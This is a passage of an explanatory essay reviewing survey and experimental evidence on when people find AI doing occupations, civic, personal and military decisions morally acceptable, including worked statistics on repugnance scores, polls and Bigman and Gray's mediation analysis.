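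They sorted the occupations by a 95% confidence interval around this average, calculated by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the average on many random resamples of the ratings to see how much it varies. They classed AI in an occupation as morally repugnant if the whole interval lay above the neutral midpoint of 4, permissible if it lay entirely below 4, and ambivalent if it included 4. About 12% of occupations, or some 110, fell into the repugnant category.

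Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes the scale as validated and names dignity, betrayal and categorical prohibition as its themes. Validating a scale normally involves showing that its items correlate with one another and that the score predicts something it should. Here the natural test is whether the score predicts that people will still reject AI when it improves. The institute reports that for occupations such as clergy, rejection doesn't change when AI becomes better, faster and cheaper. This is weaker evidence for the scale than it seems, because an item that begins "no matter how advanced" is nearly a restatement of the advanced scenario, and the same people answered both.

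*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, including one that their use is morally unacceptable. The researchers caution that such statements can't detect opposition that depends on outcomes, which would take questions that vary how well the weapons perform. Friis and Riley's Harvard survey did vary performance, but only once, and it changed cost at the same time, so it can't show whether the quality of the work or the savings won people over.

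The 12% also depends on the sample size. If answers typically lie about 1.7 points from the average, a plausible spread on a seven-point scale, then the margin of error with 25 raters is about 0.7 points. An occupation would need an average of about 4.7 to count as repugnant. With 100 raters, about 4.3 would be enough. A larger survey would probably classify more jobs as repugnant and more as permissible, leaving fewer in between.

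About 30% of occupations seem to fall between the 58% that most people would give to a better and cheaper machine and the 12% that people on average find repugnant to automate. This assumes that all the repugnant occupations are among the remaining 42%, which seems likely. Most people don't support giving the occupations in this middle group to such a machine, but on average they don't find the idea repugnant either. The Poznań commentary describes the whole 42% as ambivalent, but that figure is what remains after subtracting 58%, so it includes jobs that most people firmly want to keep for humans. Neither performance nor principle, as Friis and Riley measured them, explains the middle group. Raters may have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs, or they may have doubted that the machine would be better and cheaper.

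### Clerks, clergy and therapists

Market Designer lists ten of the occupations with their repugnance scores:

| High-scoring occupation | Score (1–7) | Low-scoring occupation | Score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and similar officials | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
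| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The low repugnance scores only partly match the idea that people accept AI for routine work. File clerks and switchboard operators fit it, as do data entry keyers, whom the Harvard institute also places among the permissible occupations. But people also don't seem to find it wrong for AI to work as a biostatistician or transportation planner, though these jobs take years of training and a biostatistician's mistake can mislead doctors about whether a drug works. A low repugnance score isn't the same as support, so these cases count against the claim that people accept AI *only* for routine work but don't quite refute it.

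The high scores are harder to explain by fear of harm, since a robot that wins the hundred metres endangers nobody. The Harvard institute finds that the off-limits jobs often involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership, and the Poznań commentary adds artists and funeral directors. According to the commentary, Riley explains the case of art by saying that a work can be valuable because a person made it. The same could be true of a sporting record or a eulogy. Physical risk may matter for childcare, where a machine's mistake could hurt a child, but it can't be the reason that childcare and the priesthood are both off-limits.

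Most of these jobs also don't centre on moral decisions. An administrative law judge does make them, for example when ruling on whether someone should lose a licence, and the score of 5.62 is some support for the claim that people refuse to let AI decide such things. But a sprinter doesn't decide who is harmed or who benefits. People can object morally to AI doing a job that involves no moral decisions, and the survey mostly measures objections of this broader sort. The 12% is therefore not the share of occupations in which people won't let AI make moral decisions.

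A survey of AI uses rather than occupations also suggests that acceptance depends on more than risk. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 U.S. adults about 100 uses, with each person seeing 12. Participants ticked which of five qualities applied to a use (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, and all five qualities together accounted for 91.4%.

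For uses by organisations, unnaturalness had the largest coefficient. With the other qualities held constant, the model predicts that a use everyone calls unnatural would score 2.62 points lower than one nobody calls unnatural. The coefficient for risk was −1.64. However, people who already dislike a use may tick more bad qualities, which would inflate the 91.4% of variation that the five qualities explained. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by giving supporters' and opponents' perceptions equal weight, the figure fell to 46.6%, which is still substantial.

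The Harvard institute also points to mismatches between what AI can do and what people will accept. School psychologists and fraud examiners are in what Friis and Riley call "moral friction zones", where AI is capable but people reject it. Cashiers and conveyor operators are in "latent zones", where people would accept automation sooner than the technology can deliver it. The resistance to AI fraud examiners is surprising because the job involves neither care nor worship, but people may want a person to be accountable for accusing someone of a crime.

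The occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionately many White and female workers. Friis and Riley infer that by protecting these jobs, resistance could worsen economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women. The pattern is a correlation across occupations, and it doesn't show whether respondents were defending care and meaning or, in some cases, jobs they look up to.

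### Imagining a better priest

Friis and Riley's test depends on people being able to imagine a machine that does the job better than a human. That is easy for a file clerk, because a better clerk loses fewer files, but it's much less clear what outperforming a priest would mean. If part of a priest's job is to believe what he preaches, a machine that believes nothing can't do the job better, whatever it costs. A respondent who rejects the machine may then be judging its performance, but the survey would count the answer as an objection on principle. The same problem arises for therapists, if what helps the client is being understood by another person.

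Some evidence on priests comes from real machines. Scientific American's *The In-Credible Robot Priest and the Limits of Robot Workers* describes Mindar, a robot priest at the Kodai-ji temple in Kyoto that is designed to resemble the Buddhist goddess of mercy. NUS BizBeat, a publication of the National University of Singapore's business school, reports experiments on responses to robot preachers. In one, participants watched either a robot or a human priest deliver a sermon on the *Tao Te Ching*. Of those who watched the human, 30% would circulate a flyer advertising the temple, compared with 18% of those who watched the robot. In another, Christians read a sermon that the researchers attributed to either a human or a chatbot, and reported less religious commitment when they thought a chatbot had written it.

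This agrees with clergy being at the top of the repugnance ranking, and it adds evidence of what people would do. But participants also rated the robots as less credible, and preachers depend largely on credibility. The experiments don't show whether people would accept a robot they found credible, or whether such a robot is possible.

Driverless cars test public acceptance of AI in a job where better performance is easy to define. UC San Diego's *Americans don't just fear driverless cars will crash* (2026) reports that more than 60% of Americans would probably or definitely avoid riding in one. About 85% expected the cars to eliminate jobs in ride-hailing, ridesharing and delivery, and more than 46% thought they would widen the income gap, while about 6% thought they would narrow it. The "better and cheaper" scenario leaves out what happens to displaced workers. People also consider those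 workers when real automation arrives, and improving the machine does not reassure them. It may worry them more, since a better machine displaces more people.

People may also approve of a technology without wanting it in their own lives. *Adopting AI* (2023) found that people with experience of AI and similar technologies were more supportive of every autonomous application it tested except weapons. But people were less supportive when the technology applied directly to their own lives, especially if it would automate something they already knew how to do. Most respondents in the Harvard survey were rating other people's work, so majority support for automating a job doesn't show that they would choose the automated service, let alone vote to automate their own job.

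Stated moral objections seem to predict behaviour to some extent. *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), which summarises follow-up research to the paper of the same name, reports that people who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization, meaning how far they treat AI as a matter of right and wrong, used AI 42% less. The conviction came before the behaviour by up to 573 days. But avoiding a chatbot is easier than turning down a cheaper AI childminder, and the finding doesn't show what people would do when acting on their objection meant giving up more.

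### An occupation is a bundle of tasks

Participants in the Harvard survey judged whole occupations, but few jobs involve only one kind of work. Clergy preach and comfort the dying, but they also keep accounts and book the hall. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, AI is poised to take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Employers will rarely have to decide whether to replace a whole occupation, such as the clergy.

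Downes and colleagues studied how people draw the line within their own jobs, asking academics and communications professionals which tasks they do and don't use generative AI for, and why. The reasons fell into two groups that resemble Friis and Riley's. Some were about what AI can do, such as its speed or inaccurate outputs, and others were about what one should do, such as being honest. People often used rules of the form "A but not B". An academic called Leanne (the names are pseudonyms) would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write all of it, because then "that wouldn't be my contribution". Isaac, who works in marketing, would use it to make infographics but not pictures of products for sale, because customers need to be able to trust those.

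Each of these professionals would let AI do some of their work, but not all of it. If Leanne had to rate "university lecturer" as a single item, her answer would depend on which part of the job came to mind. Many of the objections were about honesty and authorship, in work where nobody's life or livelihood was at risk.

Calling an occupation "off-limits" also doesn't mean that everyone objects to AI doing it. Therapists averaged 5.64, which leaves room for disagreement. When Wheeler and colleagues asked AI users about mental health and emotional support, 10.0% of answers chose complete automation, about the same as for medicine (10.4%) and workplace support (11.1%). The topics differed in how many people wanted no AI at all. An AI therapy service could find plenty of clients even if most of the public thought it should not exist.

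### Putting a price on the objection

The Harvard scenario offers one improvement of unstated size, so it can't show how large an improvement people would demand, or whether some would refuse however large the improvement. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment to test this. Registering a study means publishing its design and planned measures, ideally before collecting the data, so that researchers can't choose their outcomes after seeing the results. The study is a collaboration between the University of Cologne and Harvard University, with data collection planned for 15 to 29 May 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

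The design divides 1,500 U.S. adults into four groups of 375. Two groups consider autonomous weapons and two consider AI judges. In each pair, one group considers an AI that acts with no human involved in real time, and the other considers an AI whose decisions a human authorises or can override. Participants compare the AI system with the existing one, in which humans decide.

Participants first choose between the two systems when both produce the same results. The researchers then offer an AI that is 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% better on one dimension at a time, and go up to 100% for anyone who still refuses. The dimensions are performance (military success or public safety), fairness (protecting civilians, or treating groups equally) and cost. The improvement at which someone accepts the AI is their switching point. Chan and Kurtis call people who refuse every offer on a dimension "never-switchers",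 and those who refuse on all three come closest to principle-based resistance as Friis and Riley define it. Further questions measure trade-offs, such as how much fairness participants would give up for a given saving.

This design improves on the Harvard survey in two ways. It separates cost from quality, so it can show whether people who would accept an AI judge for fairer verdicts would also accept one to save money. It also varies human oversight between subjects, independently of performance.

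The experiment also measures behaviour. The researchers have set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in the relevant field, and participants can cancel, halve, keep, increase or double the donation. Keeping it unchanged earns the largest bonus, 75 cents, so changing it costs money. But the researchers will carry out the choice of only one randomly selected participant, and only that person will receive a bonus. Each participant has a 1 in 1,500 chance of being selected, so giving up the whole bonus costs an average of 0.05 cents. The donation is more of an incentive than the bonus, but the task is still closer to a survey question than to a real sacrifice.

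Decisions about weapons and court cases determine who is harmed, so the results should be more relevant to moral decisions than a ranking that includes athletes. They won't show whether parents would accept an AI childminder at any price, though the Harvard respondents objected most strongly to AI in childcare, therapy and worship.

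## Polls on civic, personal and military uses of AI

Clergy, judges and athletes all rank high on Friis and Riley's repugnance scale, but people may have different reasons for keeping machines out of each job. They may think the stakes are too high, feel that machines should stay out of personal subjects such as religion, or object only when no person can overrule the machine. Polls about single uses of AI help to separate these reasons, because pollsters can ask about a high-stakes use that isn't personal, or describe a decision with and without a human in charge.

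The reasons lead to different predictions. If stakes matter most, people should keep AI out of criminal investigations but let it choose whom they date. If the subject matters most, they should accept AI in criminal investigations but not in dating. If autonomy matters most, they should accept almost any use in which a person still decides.

### Ten uses in Pew's 2025 survey

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 U.S. adults, conducted in June 2025 with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection. For each of ten uses of AI, respondents said whether it should play a big role, a small role or no role, or that they weren't sure.

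| Use of AI | Big role | Small role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32% | 38% | 15% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% |
| Selecting who serves on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% |
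| Deciding how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% |

Most people accepted at least a small role for AI in the first five uses, but of these only weather forecasting is both routine and harmless to most of the people it affects. Checking benefits claims is repetitive, but a wrong flag can stop the payments a family lives on. A wrong match in a criminal investigation can jail an innocent person. Developing a medicine is neither repetitive nor low-risk. The public therefore accepts AI in more than routine, safe work, although agreeing to "a role" is a weaker commitment than handing the work over.

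The stakes don't explain the results at the bottom of the table any better. A bad match wastes an evening for two people, yet 66% wanted AI to have no part in judging who could fall in love. Faith is a harder case, since a believer may think nothing matters more.

Kennedy and colleagues contrast "heavy data analysis" with personal matters. This fits most of the list, but not jury selection and government, which are public matters that people also mostly kept from AI. In criminal justice, 61% would give AI a role in identifying suspects and only 33% in choosing jurors, though both affect whether a defendant goes to prison. Evidence can settle whether someone committed a crime, but there is no correct answer to who should sit on the jury. This resembles the difference Castelo and colleagues found between tasks people see as objective and those they see as subjective.

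In Pew's poll, 60% of respondents wanted AI to have no part in governing a country, the clearest moral decision on the list because it consists largely of distributing harm and benefit. This supports the claim that people withhold moral decisions from AI. But even more respondents rejected any role for AI in love and faith, which don't involve distributing anything among other people, so respondents also objected to uses that the claim doesn't cover.

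People with more education were more likely to accept AI for analytical uses. Among those with a postgraduate degree, 85% saw a role for AI in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school education or less. For weather forecasting, the figures were 88% and 62%. Majorities at every level of education wanted AI kept out of matchmaking, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't seem to explain that opposition, though it may explain some of the doubts about medicines.

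Pew did not specify how much autonomy the AI would have. An AI with "a small role" in governing could summarise letters from voters or recommend a tax rate, and respondents had to imagine who would decide.

### Assisting and making the final call

*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 U.S. adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The researchers asked directly about AI autonomy in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. All five are moral decisions as well as high-stakes ones, since each gives one person something that another may go without.

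Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final call without human supervision on any of them. More people would let it assist: 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. If these answers exclude one another, as the wording suggests, most people who would allow AI into a hiring decision at all also want a person to make it:

34 / (34 + 10) = 0.77

Because the share who would let AI decide alone is below 10%, 77% is a minimum. The minimum for parole is 72%.

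People who are open to AI therefore care a great deal about how much autonomy it has. But between 45% and 54% of respondents, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all, even if a person would decide. European data protection law treats a human decision-maker as an important safeguard. Some of these respondents may doubt that the person would really decide, since a busy loan officer can simply approve whatever the software recommends.

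The Rutgers team used quotas and weights to match its sample to the population, but it recruited volunteers from online panels, so the sample is less reliable than Pew's random one. People who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology than average, which would mean the true refusal rates are higher than those the team reported.

About three-quarters of respondents also wanted organisations to disclose when AI evaluates job applicants, customers or students, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Disclosure gives people a chance to object, though it doesn't remove the AI or explain its reasoning.

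Confidence in AI depends partly on politics. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely moved. Some answers about AI may therefore reflect trust in the people who control it, which better software would not change.

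### What people do with AI themselves

People who don't want an institution to use AI on them may still use it on their own problems. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 1,501 U.S. adults Morning Consult polled in May 2026 had used AI for medical information in the past week. Just as many had acted on an AI answer without checking it. These users skipped the human check that most people in the Rutgers survey wanted on decisions about others.

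The two findings are compatible. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, ask again or see a doctor, but a patient can do little if a hospital's system puts them last in the queue. People may care more about whether they can choose to use the system than about how serious the subject is.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 1,082 people in the U.S., also suggests that the stakes of a task are a poor guide to whether people will use AI for it. The survey asked whether people had used AI for various everyday tasks, would consider it, or would not. More people ruled out using AI to write an email to someone (52%) than to get health advice (42%). Writing an email is routine and low-risk, but the recipient expects to hear from the sender. Half of respondents also ruled out AI for advice on a personal matter, while only 20% ruled it out for looking up the answer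 to a question. Each respondent saw only 15 of the tasks, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the 10-point gap between email and health advice is the opposite of what we would expect if people refused AI because of risk.

People who use AI most don't seem to understand it better. The Rutgers team asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, and daily users averaged 49%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two options. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. If lack of understanding kept people from using AI, daily users should know noticeably more than everyone else. A better test would measure how well people who refuse particular uses understand AI, which these averages don't show.

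Perceptions of how well AI works are also changing slowly. Gallup asked the same questions in 2023 and 2026, and Americans still rate AI as worse than people at every task on both lists. The share who say so fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most people who changed their minds now think AI does the task about as well as a person, not better. As this continues, the performance-based resistance Friis and Riley describe should shrink, although people have little reason to switch to AI if they think it is only about as good as a person.

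People's general feelings about AI are a poor guide to which uses they will accept. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, yet 73% of Pew's respondents would let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day activities.

### Six military uses in nine countries

Much of the international polling is equally general. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), brings together surveys from more than 30 countries, mainly on overall sentiment, jobs, trust and regulation. *Beyond Killer Robots* reports a survey of fewer countries about specific uses of AI. Ipsos ran it online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland).

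The researchers, Andreas Jungherr, Antonia Schlude and Adrian Rauchfleisch, described six military uses of AI, three non-lethal and three lethal. In each set, the AI's authority increases from supporting a decision that people make later, to offering suggestions from which a "human in the loop" chooses, to acting alone. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The table gives the simple average of the nine national means.

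| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | 5.27 (finding supply routes in satellite images) | 5.15 (recommending evacuation routes) | 5.10 (controlling drones that disrupt communications) |
| Lethal | 5.05 (identifying targets for air strikes) | 4.92 (suggesting attack options in combat) | 4.51 (destroying enemy units without human intervention) |

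Reading down a column shows the effect of lethality, and reading along a row shows the effect of autonomy. Lethality lowers support by 0.22 points for decision support and 0.23 with a human in the loop, but by 0.59 when the AI acts alone. Full autonomy costs 0.17 points in the non-lethal row and 0.54 in the lethal one. The extra loss when the two occur together is:

(5.05 − 4.51) − (5.27 − 5.10) = 0.37

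If the two effects added up, the last cell would be about 4.88. People seem to mind killing by machine more than they mind AI in killing or autonomy in machines. But the drop is modest. Individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a drop of 0.54 is roughly a third of a standard deviation, between small and medium by the usual rule of thumb.

Average support was above the midpoint of 4 for every use in every country, except for the fully autonomous weapon in Britain, which scored 3.89. The weapon was the least popular use in every country, scoring 4.15 in Germany, 4.31 in the United States and 5.06 in Taiwan. But only about 5% of the variation in overall support was between countries, so two people from the same country usually differed far more than the British and Taiwanese averages did.

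The military survey is strong evidence against the idea that people accept AI only where little can go wrong. Choosing targets for air strikes is among the most serious decisions anyone can make, and the average rating was 5.05.

The design separates the two factors less cleanly than the table suggests. All six uses have high stakes. An error in an evacuation route can kill soldiers, and the supply routes that AI finds in satellite images are likely to become targets. The rows differ in whether the AI takes a direct part in killing. Each cell also contains a single scenario, so the ratings reflect whatever else is distinctive about it, such as the appeal of getting people to safety. And only the autonomous weapon's description includes the phrase "without human intervention". The description of the drones that disrupt communications doesn't rule out a human operator who can stop them. Part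 of the 0.37 may therefore arise because only one of the two descriptions says that no human is involved.

The averages probably also overstate support. Respondents could answer "cannot assess", and the rate of such answers ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. In total, 1,097 people (12%) rated none of the six uses. They tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy and to see fewer benefits in AI than those who answered.

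### Why principled opposition predicts so little

One of the survey's three statements of principled opposition is that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Respondents across the nine countries rated their agreement with it at 6.0 out of 7 on average. To find out whether this principle predicts opposition to military AI, the researchers estimated how support changes when one attitude rises by a standard deviation and the others stay the same.

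| Support for | Principled opposition | Belief in AI's benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The three non-lethal uses | +0.04 | +0.58 |
| All six uses | −0.02 | +0.63 |
| The three lethal uses | −0.08 | +0.68 |
| The fully autonomous weapon | −0.17 | +0.74 |

The belief that a machine must never kill without human control predicts almost nothing about approval across all six uses, because it applies to only one of them. Someone who holds it can consistently approve of AI that reads satellite images or suggests targets to an officer. Such people are even slightly more favourable than others to the non-lethal uses, and averaging these with the lethal ones cancels out most of the relationship. The belief starts to matter when the scenario involves a machine killing without human control.

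Even there it matters less than general optimism about AI, whose coefficient is about four times as large. More hawkish respondents were also more favourable to all six uses taken together (+0.23), but the link was weaker for the autonomous weapon (+0.13).

Americans gave 6.05 to the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.31 they gave to a weapon that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The researchers described the weapon as a *defence* system, and expect that an offensive one would meet more principled opposition. Respondents may have pictured something that shoots down incoming missiles. Agreeing with a general principle is also easier than applying it when that means giving up a military advantage.

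The wording of the statements may hide part of the relationship. Agreement with each of the three counts as opposition, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on opposition. They may also give the weapons high ratings, which would make the principle look less influential than it is. The same habit could help explain the odd result that people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI (+0.13). Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch suggest instead that people who find AI dangerous want their own army to have it because rival armies will. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

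Rating how appropriate a weapon is differs from judging a particular strike. Experiments on drone strikes ask people to judge the same decision made by a human and by a machine, so they come closer to testing whether people withhold moral decisions from AI.

### Raising the stakes with real payments

Opinion polls can't show what people would give up to keep a machine out of a serious decision. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, gave 143 German students a choice that affected their pay. Each student played a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out a service. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. They received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded.

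The researchers determined success by drawing a card in front of the student from a pack of ten, with seven winning cards for the algorithm and six for the experts. Choosing the algorithm therefore paid €2.80 on average and choosing the experts €2.40, a difference of 40 cents. The payment did not depend on whether an algorithm could really do the job.

Only the story changed. Each student saw one of six services and rated its gravity from 0 to 10 before choosing.

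| Service | Average gravity | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% |
| Selecting recipes for meal boxes | 7.87 | 61% |
| Matching people on a dating site | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% |

The students chose the algorithm less often when more was at stake. In the three serious scenarios 50.7% chose it, compared with 70.8% in the three trivial ones (p = 0.014). Each extra point of gravity went with a fall of 3.9 percentage points in the share who chose it (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought students would think harder about serious decisions. They call the result "the tragedy of algorithm aversion", since people turn down the better option where a failure does the most damage.

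The result supports the idea that stakes matter, but the six scenarios also differ in other ways. Reading a brain scan is more complex than choosing a recipe, and weather forecasters have relied on computers for decades. Assessing a criminal case raises moral questions that forecasting the weather does not. The students also rated choosing recipes nearly as grave as assessing criminal cases, which is odd. Each scenario had only 22 to 25 students, so the order of the individual percentages is unreliable.

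The most surprising result in the table is for dating. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents wanted AI to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, but 18 of 24 students chose the algorithm to run a dating service. The students were young and had read that the algorithm did better. They were also playing a business owner and earning money from the better option. The opposition Pew found may be much weaker among people who have been told that a machine is good at matchmaking and who won't be going on the dates themselves.

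Some of the same researchers later ran a cleaner test, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026). They told 150 students that they were managers with a complex business decision to make. The students could follow an experienced consultant who was right 60% of the time or a computer program that was right 70% of the time, and they earned €1 if the decision succeeded. Only the stakes varied. Half the students read that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half read that failure could threaten the company's survival.

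When little was at stake, 13 of 75 students (17.3%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (30.7%) when the company's survival was at stake. The 13-point difference just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 27 points. The researchers put more weight on the 99 business students, among whom the shares were 11.5% and 36.2% (p = 0.008). Subtracting them from the totals leaves 51 other students, who chose the consultant less often when a lot was at stake (six of 28, or 21%) than when little was (seven of 23, or 30%). These groups are too small to show a real reversal, but the effect of stakes in this experiment comes entirely from the business students.

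The 2026 experiment is still the best evidence in these studies on the effect of stakes alone, because a consultant's forecast about a business decision has little moral content. It suggests that high stakes make some people avoid an algorithm even when no moral question arises, though 52 of the 75 students still followed the program when the company's survival was in question.

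## Nine experiments on machines making moral decisions

The business experiment varied the stakes and raised no moral question. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) kept the moral question the same and varied whether a person or a machine answered it. Its nine experiments are the best-known evidence that people withhold moral decisions from AI.

Most of the experiments work the same way. Bigman and Gray recruited people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid most of them 20 or 30 cents. About 120 people read each version of a story, then said how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that it was appropriate for the decider to make such decisions, that the decider should be the one to make them, and that the decider should be forbidden from making them.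 The permissibility rating is the average of the three answers, with the last one reversed.

Bigman and Gray define aversion as finding a machine's moral decision less acceptable than a human's. Someone who objects to both decisions is therefore still averse to machines if they object more to the machine's.

### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

| Study | Decision | Human | Machine | Gap |
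|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-and-death decisions while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| 2 | Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 3 | Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| 4, repeated | The same, with no mention of compassion | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 |
| 5 | Drone strike, failed and successful versions combined | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
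| 6 | Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

Study 1 tested only the principle. Participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or "an autonomous computer program" would make them. They rated the program 1.53 points lower than the human driver, a Cohen's d of 1.60, which is twice the usual threshold for a large effect. The program's average rating was 2.80, just below the midpoint of 3, so on average people were closer to undecided than to outright refusal.

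Participants were much harsher about parole. In Study 2 the machine was CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions, and the human decider was a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. The committee had advantages besides being human, since it had several members with relevant expertise and CompNet had no stated expertise in parole. Participants also read that parole depends on things like the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, which probably made a supercomputer seem a poor choice.

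Participants in these two studies didn't learn how the decisions turned out, so they may have rated the machine lower because they expected it to decide badly. Bigman and Gray dealt with this by telling participants the outcome, which was the same whether the human or the machine decided. In Study 3 a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. In Study 4 a military drone over Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet orders a missile strike, which misses him and kills four children on their way to school.

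Participants rated the machine lower in both stories, although it made the same choice with the same result. But they also rated Dr. Jones and Colonel Jones below the midpoint of the scale. Many participants seem to have felt that nobody should have made these decisions, or that a decision that killed a child was wrong whoever made it.

People rated the machine lower than the human even when the decision turned out well. In half of the stories in Study 5, the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. Success raised the average rating of the two deciders from 2.37 to 3.08, but it didn't reliably change the difference between them (p = 0.112). In Study 6, Jason survived and regained control of his body. HealthComp scored 2.71 and Dr. Jones 3.43, a gap of 0.72 (d = 0.62), which is the smallest in the table. The machine that saved Jason still scored slightly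 lower than the doctor whose decision killed him in Study 3.

These ratings are much lower than those in the nine-country survey of military AI, where even the fully autonomous weapon had an average rating above the midpoint. Many of Bigman and Gray's participants had just read about dead schoolchildren, and they also had to say whether the machine should be forbidden from deciding.

### Perceiving a mind

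Bigman and Gray explain the gap through mind perception, the degree to which people see something as having a mind. Earlier research by Gray and others found that people judge minds on two dimensions: agency, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience, the capacity to feel, for example, pain or fear. People see adult humans as high in both, and machines as having some agency but almost no experience. Bigman and Gray propose that people want anyone or anything that makes moral decisions to have both. The idea is an old one in philosophy. Kant held that moral decisions require reason, and Hume held that they also require feeling.

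After the stories, participants rated the decider's mind from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In most of the studies, three questions covered agency (whether the decider could communicate, think and plan) and three covered experience (whether it could feel pain, happiness and fear). In Study 3, Dr. Jones scored 4.10 for agency and 3.96 for experience, while HealthComp scored 2.31 and 1.12. The machines' experience ratings were near the bottom of the scale, between 1.08 and 1.26, in every experiment in the table that measured them.

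Study 3 told participants that HealthComp was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that Dr. Jones had a great capacity for it, which may partly explain the low experience rating. But when Bigman and Gray reran Study 4 without such descriptions, CompNet's experience rating was 1.08, slightly lower than before. People evidently assume that a computer has no feelings, even when nobody tells them so.

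### A mediation analysis with the numbers

Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to test whether these ratings could account for the gap. The method splits the effect of one variable on another into a part that runs through a third variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Here the effect is the difference between machine and human, and the mediators are perceived agency and perceived experience. The analysis takes three steps, which I'll illustrate with Study 3.

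The first step measures the total effect. The researchers coded the machine as 1 and the human as −1 and found that permissibility fell by 0.45 per unit. The codes are two units apart, so 0.45 is half of the 0.90 gap in the table.

The second step measures how far the machine falls short on each mediator. On the same coding, its agency was 0.90 lower and its experience 1.42 lower.

The third step predicts permissibility from the decider, agency and experience together. Each extra point of perceived agency went with a rise of about 0.26 in permissibility, and so did each extra point of experience. (Both slopes follow from dividing the published effects by the shortfalls.) Multiplying each shortfall by its slope gives the part of the effect that runs through each mediator:

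through agency = −0.90 × 0.26 = −0.23

through experience = −1.42 × 0.26 = −0.37

What remains is the direct effect, the difference between machine and human when their mind ratings are equal. It was 0.16, and the parts add up to the total apart from rounding:

−0.23 − 0.37 + 0.16 = −0.44

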